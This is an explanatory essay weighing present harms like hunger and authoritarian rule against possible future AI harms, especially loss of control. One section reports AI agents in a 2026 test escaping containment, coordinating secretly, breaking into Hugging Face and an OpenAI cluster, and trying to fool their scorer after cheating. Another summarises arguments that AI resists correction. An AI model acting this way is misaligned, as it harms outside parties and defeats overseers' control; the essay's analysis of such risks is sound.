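# Possible Future AI Harm and Existing Harms in Public Priority-Setting

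## What separates an existing harm from a possible future one?

Priority-setting means deciding which problems get scarce attention, money, staff or law first. Governments and international bodies have long set priorities among problems that people can already see, such as hunger, disease and repression. They now also consider advanced artificial intelligence, largely because of what it may do later. Such decisions might affect a two-year-old with severe acute malnutrition, the most dangerous form of undernutrition, who needs treatment this week. They might also affect a person who could die if an advanced AI system escaped human control. A clinic can weigh, diagnose and treat the child, but nobody can say who the other person is or whether he or she will ever be in danger.

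The child is one of many, and agencies have counted them fairly well. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026), in which the UN refugee agency and its partners summarise the year's Global Report on Food Crises, reports that 35.5 million children were acutely malnourished in 2025, nearly 10 million of them severely. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), a joint news release from the World Health Organization and other agencies, reports that more than 100,000 children aged 1 to 59 months died directly of severe acute malnutrition in 2024. Treatment for the condition is cheap and proven.

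The second person's danger is called loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, adds to this definition that there would be no clear path to regaining control. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. That assessment used evidence published before December 2025, so it applies to last year's systems.

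### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to someone's life, health, rights or livelihood that has happened or is happening. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A child's malnutrition is a harm, while an AI system able to evade its operators would be a hazard until it harmed someone.

For AI, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, has put this line in writing. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

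- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard lists the same harms, but covers events that "could plausibly lead" to one of them. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, included both definitions in a common format that governments can use to report incidents.

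The hazard category is wide. Perset and Aranda include near misses and any other AI-related risk that could lead to an incident. A hospital system that malfunctioned without hurting anyone is a hazard, and so is a scenario that exists only in a research paper. They also grade hazards by severity. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to deaths or to an AI disaster, meaning a disruption that may exceed a society's capacity to cope. Loss of control on a deadly scale would count as a serious hazard. But "plausibly" has no numerical threshold, so a one-in-ten chance of killing people and a one-in-ten-thousand chance might both qualify.

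A possible future harm can, at least in principle, be quantified as a risk. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page as of May 2026. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a plain-language companion to the 2024 definitions, gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant, which is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area because the consequences would be worse.

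The malnourished child has already been harmed, but on this definition she also faces a risk, because malnutrition may kill her. "Existing harm" and "risk" can therefore overlap, though people often use them as opposites. The Act's category of "systemic risk", which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, includes both, since it covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety and rights.

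### Relief is also about the future

Policy can change only the future. No one can help the children whom malnutrition killed in 2024, and a donor who pays for therapeutic food this month does so to reduce a child's future suffering and prevent the child's death. Some of the deaths prevented would have come much later and been attributed to another cause, since malnutrition weakens immunity and makes children more likely to die of common infections. A relief budget is therefore largely a prevention budget with a short delay, which the usual contrast between helping people now and worrying about the future overlooks.

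What mainly differs is the ground for expecting the harm.

Forecasts of child deaths rest on a measured rate. The UN's inter-agency group on child mortality (UN IGME) estimates how many children die and how fast mortality is falling, then carries that rate forward. Its *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) projects that, at the current rate of decline, 27.3 million children will die before their fifth birthday between 2025 and 2030. That is about 4.5 million a year, a little below the 4.9 million of 2024. The figure covers every cause of death, not only hunger. Most of these deaths lie in the future, as an AI catastrophe would, but hardly anyone doubts that something close to them will happen unless policy changes.

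Projecting from past trends can go wrong. According to WHO, the pace of reduction has slowed by more than 60 per cent since 2015, so anyone who extended the 2000 to 2015 trend would have predicted too few deaths. Still, the error would have been in how many millions of deaths to expect, and later counts would have shown it.

Loss of control has no measured rate because the feared kind of event has not happened, so researchers have to estimate its likelihood from separate factors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two. The first is capability, meaning whether systems can, or soon will be able to, copy themselves without help, resist being shut down, or improve the software that surrounds them. The second is propensity, meaning how often systems use such abilities and why. People's choices also matter, since someone could deliberately release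 a highly autonomous system.

Theory then has to connect these parts into a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes the usual argument. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. Staying in operation and gaining resources will help the system reach whatever goal it ends up with. It may improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it is too capable for them to stop.

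A critic can dispute any of these steps, and an argument that needs all of them is no more probable than the least probable one. But they describe only one route to loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The paper also notes that work on the subject often does not define control or exactly what people would lose. Two experts who give very different odds may therefore have different events in mind. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of the 2026 safety report that some experts call loss of control implausible while others find it "sufficiently likely", whereas there is no comparable dispute over whether malnutrition will kill children next year.

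There can be evidence about the risk of an event that has never happened. Researchers have tested models for shutdown resistance and autonomous replication, which are parts of the feared event. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Harmful behavior seen in a test may also never recur in real use.

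### Five differences

| | Hunger | Loss of control of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Has the harm occurred? | Yes. Millions of children are acutely malnourished now. | Not in the form feared. |
| What evidence supports the forecast? | Surveys, estimated deaths and a measured trend | Capability tests, laboratory studies, modelling and theory |
| Can anyone name the victims? | Often. A clinic has the child's name and weight. | No. They could be anyone, including people not yet born. |
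| Is the remedy relief or prevention? | Both. Treatment works after the harm has begun. | Almost entirely prevention |
| Can anyone observe success afterwards? | Largely. Later surveys show whether hunger fell. | Hardly. A quiet decade has several explanations. |

The contrast over names is softer than the table makes it look. A nurse knows every child on her ward, but she usually cannot tell which of them would have died without treatment, so the death she averts is partly a statistic even to her. (Whether a victim whom people can name has the stronger moral claim is a separate question.)

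The two kinds of harm differ more in whether they can be remedied. A government that reacts late to hunger has failed some children but can still save others. Loss of control is defined partly by the lack of a clear way to regain it, so a government that waits may be unable to repair the damage. Yet prevention has to begin while the evidence is thin. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The safety report calls this the "evidence dilemma." Donors face a version of it when they consider paying ahead of a forecast drought, but not when they treat a child who is already ill.

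Success is easier to observe when the harm already exists. *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), by FAO, IFAD, UNICEF, WFP and WHO, estimates that 645 million people went hungry in 2025, 43 million fewer than in 2022. The figure shows that hunger fell, but not which policies, if any, deserve the credit. A loss of control over AI might be all too visible, but if ten years passed without one, the reason could be good safeguards, luck, or a danger that was never real. Officials could usefully check whether AI systems resist shutdown less often in tests, but that would measure the hazard and not the harm averted.

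### Future, uncertain, large and speculative

Debate about AI tends to combine four distinctions into one word, usually "long-term" or "existential" (an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers who spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" issues were mixing up four things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off the effects lie, how certain the effects are and how extreme they would be. Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary separately. A current system can have distant effects, for example, if an algorithm that treats people unfairly fixes an inequality in place for generations.

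A dispute about AI risk shows how people can confuse when a harm might occur with whether it is real. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on the date. Etzioni had shown, at most, that the danger was distant. The survey did not settle whether the danger was real or whether work on it now would do any good.

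Both sceptics and people who take the danger seriously have this habit. Swoboda and colleagues found the AI executive Aidan Gomez using "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasting them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. They also found Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report and takes the danger seriously, apparently using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the paper criticises both camps on this point.

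Being uncertain is different from being speculative, though Prunkl and Whittlestone group the two together. A life insurer does not know which customers will die this year, but it has good figures for how many will, so its uncertainty comes with reliable odds. A claim is speculative when there is little data behind the odds themselves. Most estimates of the chance of losing control of AI are speculative in this sense, though they need not remain so, and the chance is not necessarily small. The size of a harm is a separate question, since the hunger of 645 million people is an enormous harm but not a speculative one.

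Separating the words makes the mixed cases easy to find. Most of the 27.3 million child deaths are still in the future, but they are nearly certain without a change of course. Another mixed case is anaemia, which affected 30.7 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 in 2023. The five UN agencies behind the hunger estimate project that this share will reach 32.6 per cent by 2030.

A harm can also be present but poorly measured, as hunger sometimes is. WHO warns that death records frequently miss severe acute malnutrition as an underlying cause, so the toll of 100,000 is probably a substantial underestimate. Counts of acute hunger have larger gaps. The 2025 total of 266 million people in 47 countries and territories was lower than the year before, but UNHCR and its partners attribute the apparent fall largely to missing data. Eighteen countries and territories had no comparable figures, including Burkina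 Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, which together had more than 27 million people in need of urgent help in 2024. Funding for the response to food crises has dropped to the level of nearly a decade ago, and fewer countries can now produce reliable estimates. As a policy target, hunger has a great advantage over AI because people can measure it, but only where someone still funds the surveys.

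## Is AI only a future risk, and are hunger, rights violations and authoritarianism only present harms?

The surveys used to count hungry people also help to forecast hunger. Much of the world's data on acute hunger comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a common scale that UN agencies, governments and aid organisations use to judge how bad a food crisis is. An IPC analysis usually gives each place a current classification for the present weeks or months and a projected one for a future period.

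The IPC Global Partners' *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual* (2021) has separate scales for acute food insecurity, chronic food insecurity and acute malnutrition. Aid agencies usually mean the acute food insecurity scale when they count people in "Phase 3 or above", who need urgent help. That scale has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and a fifth called catastrophe for households and famine for areas. Analysts use the same phases to classify current conditions and to project future ones. For the current classification, they weigh evidence on what people eat, how they are coping, how many are malnourished and how many have died. For the projection, they also write down assumptions about rain, prices, fighting and aid, choose the most likely scenario, and judge which phase it would put people in.

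Lesotho is a recent example. An analysis on the Food Security Portal, a website that collects these releases, put more than 234,000 rural people in Phase 3 or above between May and September 2026, and then projected the situation from October 2026 to March 2027. An earlier analysis of Afghanistan, on the same site, has two projections. Analysts counted about 13.8 million people in Phase 3 or above in September and October 2025, and expected 17.4 million in the winter lean season and about 13.8 million again around the harvest. So in the autumn of 2025, some 3.6 million Afghans were not yet acutely hungry but probably would be by winter. The agencies planned for this possible future harm alongside the existing one.

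### When hunger becomes famine

The IPC reserves the word "famine" for an area that crosses three thresholds together:

- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000, or four children under five in every 10,000, die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease

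A household can reach IPC Phase 5 in an area that is not in famine. According to the *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025), this happens when fewer than a fifth of people are in Phase 5, or when malnutrition and deaths have not, "or not yet", reached the famine thresholds. A famine declaration therefore confirms deaths that have already occurred. Analysts can also issue a "risk of famine" statement when famine has a realistic chance of happening but is not the most likely outcome.

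In August 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate and projected that it would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September. Across the Gaza Strip, more than half a million people were in Phase 5, and analysts expected that number to reach nearly 641,000. By December, after a ceasefire, the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine. Such projections depend on what the warring parties do next. Governments have often been slow to respond even to clear warnings.

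The number of people in acute hunger worldwide fell from 296 million in 2024 to 266 million in 2025, largely because of missing data. The share of the analysed population affected rose slightly, from 22.3 to 22.9 per cent, according to *Food crises* (2026), a summary by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. These shares also cover different sets of countries and territories, 53 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, and the *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026) has comparable data for both years for only 31. Each yearly total adds up the countries' peaks, so it is not the number of people who were hungry on any one day.

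The number of people in Phase 5, the worst category, rose from about 155,000 in two countries and territories in 2016 to 1.4 million in six in 2025, according to the Food Security Cluster's *The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises* (2026). Preliminary projections for 2026 showed no improvement.

Even the figures for current hunger are estimates. Researchers who examined about 10,000 IPC assessments from 2017 to 2023 found that analysts tended to place borderline areas just below Phase 3, the level meant to trigger aid. They estimated that the assessments missed roughly one in five acutely hungry people. Hunger figures therefore depend partly on judgement even for the present, and a large part of them is projection.

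### Rights and authoritarian rule

Researchers score countries on freedom because its loss can't be counted as directly as malnourished children. The V-Dem Institute, at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate conditions such as the fairness of elections, the independence of courts and the freedom of the press, then combines their ratings into indices from 0 to 1. Freedom House, a research and advocacy group in Washington, has its own analysts score each country or territory from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *The report Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

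Both organisations publish levels, meaning where a country stands now, and trends, meaning the direction in which it is moving. Readers easily confuse the two. On the trend, the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 9 per cent in 2005. On the level, Democracy Without Borders, a campaign organisation, noted in its account of the report that 74 per cent of people live in autocracies.

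The two groups overlap, but neither contains the other. A long-standing dictatorship whose score does not change belongs to the 74 per cent but not the 41 per cent. The United States is the opposite case. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by 24 per cent in a year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. V-Dem still counts it as a democracy, however, and found its elections stable so far. Someone who cares most about people living under repression today would look first at countries' current level of democracy, while someone who wants to keep more countries from becoming repressive would look at the trend.

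The measured decline in democracy also depends on whether countries are weighted by population. Our World in Data, a research site that charts V-Dem's figures, found that the average country was only slightly less democratic than at the 2012 peak of 0.53. When countries are weighted by population, the average fell from 0.49 in 2012 to 0.38 in 2025. Declines in a few very populous countries account for much of the difference.

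Freedom House's figures show a similar effect. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that 54 countries lost ground in 2025 and 35 gained, the twentieth consecutive year of decline. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 21 per cent of people live in countries rated Free, down from 46 per cent. Much of that fall came in a single step in the 2021 edition, when Freedom House lowered India's score from 71 to 67. That four-point drop moved India from Free to Partly Free, which reclassified more than a billion people without a comparable fall in their freedoms.

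Not every political scientist accepts that democracy is in broad decline worldwide. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at more objective indicators, such as whether incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. They suggested that the experts who rate countries may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers disputed this, partly because modern leaders often weaken democracy in ways that such indicators miss. The two sides disagree about the size of the trend, but few on either side doubt that many people live without basic rights.

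Extending the current trend to 2045 also means assuming that it will continue, which neither organisation's score shows. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) found that about half of the episodes of democratic decline since 1900 were later reversed.

Authoritarian rule is partly a hazard in the sense used in the previous section. When police beat a peaceful protester, they violate her rights, and the harm has already happened. A government that strips parliament of its powers may not injure anyone immediately, but it can then jail its critics more easily later. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the American president fell by a third in 2025, and much of the worry about that decline concerns what it may allow.

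### Harm that automated systems have already done

AI is also not only a future risk, because automated systems have been violating rights for years. In one well-documented case, which began in 2013 and has since ended, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to decide which applications for childcare allowance its staff should check for fraud. The model scored each application, and officials manually reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described the model as self-learning and reported that officials were not told why it had flagged a family. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

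The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records for about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Officials applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its whole childcare allowance, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

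The model helped officials choose whom to investigate, but a harsh law and a suspicious bureaucracy did most of the damage to these families. Some of the wrongful investigations did not depend on the model. Still, software contributed to the discrimination, which was an existing harm and required no advanced AI. It would count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition because the use of an AI system contributed to a violation of rights.

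*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps an autocratic government suppress protest. The researchers matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news coverage, by place and time with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

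Unrest might have fallen without the technology, so the team used the weather to test whether it worked. People protest more in good weather, but good weather increased unrest less where local police had bought more facial recognition. The researchers concluded that the purchases suppressed protest. They also found that firms produced about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, and that these firms were more likely to export.

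The weather comparison is a clever way to test for causation, but the protest data came from news reports, which censors can suppress. If the places that bought more cameras also censored more, unreported protests may account for some of the apparent calm. The study also ends before chatbots and other generative AI became common.

More recent evidence covers newer tools but measures their effects less well. In February 2025 OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* that it had banned accounts whose users, apparently in China, had asked ChatGPT to help write and debug code for a monitoring tool. The users said the tool searched Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded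 by Australia's defence department, traces the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from Chinese and other developers 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. Someone who asks such a model about a banned subject may never learn that information is missing. The study does not show how many people this misleads or whether it changes what they do. V-Dem found the sharpest global decline in freedom of expression, though governments caused much of that decline by older means, such as closing newspapers and jailing journalists.

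### The agent incidents of 2026

Discrimination and surveillance are harms that people do with AI. AI agents, however, can carry out a task over many steps, using software tools. In July 2026, agents caused serious harm to outsiders without any human direction. Until then, the idea that this might happen had rested mostly on laboratory tests and argument.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got around both limits through a shared internal service. They entered an application run by a customer of a cloud company, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data there. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's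 own research clusters.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Many of the agents had been given tasks they could not complete as intended. They had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade, so the attack did not help them.

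Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data, and it found only on 20 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access as early as May.

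Several risks that had been hypothetical therefore occurred. Agents got out of the environment their developer had built to contain them. They cooperated in large numbers without being told to, and entered the systems of companies that had no part in the test. Their developer failed to notice in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had already found in exercises in April and June 2025 that monitoring and response at AI laboratories lagged behind what models could do, according to its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The incident also answers part of the previous section's objection that behavior in a test may never recur in real use, because the agents in this test reached real systems.

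But none of this was loss of control in the full sense, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it. OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs and locked away the main model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Neither account reports any deaths or physical damage. The agents' recorded reasoning was mostly about passing a test. Some agents declined to join and wrote that the attack was unethical. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate whether agents like these would do something far worse in other circumstances. They also did not examine whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

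Their independence also had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said the removals hid nothing important to their conclusions. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it.

Experts disagree about what kind of event this was. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, describes it as the first known case of its kind. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, strongly disagrees. She says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI neglected basic engineering, and that talk of autonomous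 machines helps the company avoid blame and advertise its products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls it a "normal accident", a term from the study of industrial disasters for a failure that complicated, tightly connected systems tend to produce sooner or later.

OpenAI's own figures partly support Khlaaf. It had run the tests without the protections it applies to its public products, and it later found that adding some of them could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. This suggests that the attack was preventable, although OpenAI ran this later test itself, after the attack. However, careful companies sometimes leave protections off. Khlaaf's argument is relevant to who was responsible and how to prevent a repeat, but an accident that good practice would have prevented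 is still a harm, and this one has already happened.

### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present AI harms may lead to future ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

In the decisive version, a single extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. As in the argument from the previous section, the system pursues the wrong goal and resists correction. In Kasirzadeh's account, it soon reaches so much of the world's infrastructure that nothing can restrain it. Most writing on existential risk from AI has been about something like this.

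In the accumulative version, no single system is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. Many smaller harms from AI build up and make one another worse, until institutions are too weak to absorb a shock. Kasirzadeh describes the steps using ideas from the study of complex systems. A disturbance starts in one area, such as the job market, and spreads to others that depend on it. Some effects reinforce their causes and grow. Eventually society passes a threshold, after which an event it would once have survived causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

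She illustrates this by imagining the world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals attack badly protected household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, and people, who no longer trust any source of information, riot. Governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

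If Kasirzadeh is right, the usual choice between present harms and existential risk is partly false, since preventing discrimination, manipulation or mass surveillance now could also lower the chance of a later collapse. But this does not apply to every present harm, because she says that not all social risks from AI have existential implications, and her scenario uses only those that could weaken whole systems.

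She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. She replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest of the world. The example supports only part of her argument. The pandemic spread almost everywhere, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, and the hypothesis requires a permanent collapse.

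The second objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would leave out the interactions that matter. She proposes monitoring for early warning signs and testing the idea with computer simulations. This is a reasonable research programme, but not yet evidence. The paper does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it is hard to imagine what observation would count against the hypothesis. It would fit both ten years of worsening but survivable harms and ten years in which societies adapted.

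Another difficulty is that Kasirzadeh's scenario may still need a decisive event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive moment. He could accept everything in her scenario up to the blackout and say that the earlier harms only made the world more fragile. Her definition allows a modest shock to destroy a weakened society, but the shock in her example is an enormous cyberattack on three continents, which would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society.

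The Chinese study found a feedback loop of the general kind she describes: unrest led governments to buy surveillance, the surveillance reduced unrest, and the contracts helped firms develop better technology. Yet this made the government more stable rather than more fragile. If such loops end in an existential loss, it may be through a repressive order that nobody can remove, which would fit the part of the definition about humanity permanently losing its prospects. In the Dutch case, by contrast, institutions could still correct a severe injustice, at least in part. Journalists, lawyers, parliament and a regulator exposed it, and the government fell. The accumulative hypothesis amounts to the claim that institutions might one day be unable to correct such harms.

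### The four problems, present and projected

| Problem | Present part | Projected part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 266 million people in Phase 3 or above in 2025, of whom 1.4 million were in Phase 5 | IPC classifications for the coming months; no improvement expected in 2026 |
| Rights violations | Violence against protesters, censorship, and discrimination by officials, sometimes with the help of software | Further losses if the decline in civil liberties continues; wider use of AI in surveillance and censorship |
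| Authoritarian rule | 74 per cent of people live in autocracies | Further decline in the countries, home to 41 per cent of people, that are already becoming more autocratic; many such declines have reversed |
| Advanced AI | Agents have broken into companies' systems without human direction | Loss of control with no clear way to regain it, or a collapse after many smaller harms |

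## Can relief now and prevention later be measured on one scale?

People who compare relief with prevention often use expected loss, the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 100 lives, the same as a certain loss of 100. Relief removes losses that would almost surely have happened, while prevention usually makes a loss less likely but no smaller. Since both reduce expected loss, a donor can ask which reduces it more for the same money.

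### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures. A donor has $100 million. Relief costs $5,000 for each life it saves, so the whole budget would save 20,000 people. The donor could instead pay for work to prevent a catastrophe that would kill one billion people. The two options are equal when the cut in probability, multiplied by one billion lives, comes to 20,000:

20,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

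The break-even point is a reduction of 1 in 50,000 in the chance of catastrophe, such as a fall from 1 per cent to 0.998 per cent. If prevention lowers the chance by more than that, it saves more lives on average than relief does.

If the catastrophe is ten years away and the donor discounts future lives by 3 per cent a year, a life saved then counts as 1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or about 0.74 of a life saved today. The billion lives count as 744 million, and the break-even point becomes about 1 in 37,000. At 1.5 per cent a year it would be about 1 in 43,000, and at 3.5 per cent about 1 in 35,000.

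So over a decade the discount rate makes little difference compared with the probability estimate. Leaving discounting aside, a programme that cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 would save a million lives on average, fifty times as many as relief would. If it cut the chance by only 1 in 10 million, it would save 100 lives on average, and the donor should clearly have bought food. Two well-informed advisers could hold these two views, and the donor could not use the arithmetic to choose between them.

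### How good are the probability estimates?

The donor needs the difference between the chance of catastrophe with the programme and the chance without it. There are no past cases from which to estimate either, and specialists disagree even about the chance without the programme. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In the survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, but people who already worry are also more likely to study the subject.

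In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to pool expert judgement using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

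The experts on average saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome from 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 per cent, followed by AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12 per cent, but five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including environmental harm and a combined category of inequality and unemployment.

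The donor cannot use these percentages directly in the calculation. The researchers counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it involved, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. One million deaths is a thousandth of the toll in the example, and a $100 billion loss may involve no deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

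They also warned that their thresholds might not be equivalent. They suggested that an authoritarian government nobody could ever remove might be as bad as 100 million deaths, although their scale equated it with one million. Anyone weighing lost rights against lost lives faces this difficulty before estimating any probabilities.

The estimates have other limits. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting. Some had volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Nearly four-fifths came from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only familiar risks, so some averages rest on as few as 34 people. Saeri and colleagues present the averages as a summary of what experts believe, and do not claim that such events would happen that often. Readers cannot add the 18 figures together, because one disaster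 could belong under several headings. The survey closed months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the answers do not reflect that evidence.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and finally with the other group. Most spent dozens of hours on it, yet substantial disagreement remained. Specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the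 lower figure for its most optimistic scenario.

A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried specialists gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The participants do not represent expert opinion as a whole, but their estimates show how widely careful people can disagree. If the donor used these estimates for the hypothetical catastrophe, then to match relief, the $100 million would have to remove one ten-thousandth of the risk at 20 per cent, or one sixtieth at 0.12 per cent.

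The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares answers to 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions with what happened. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave them 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

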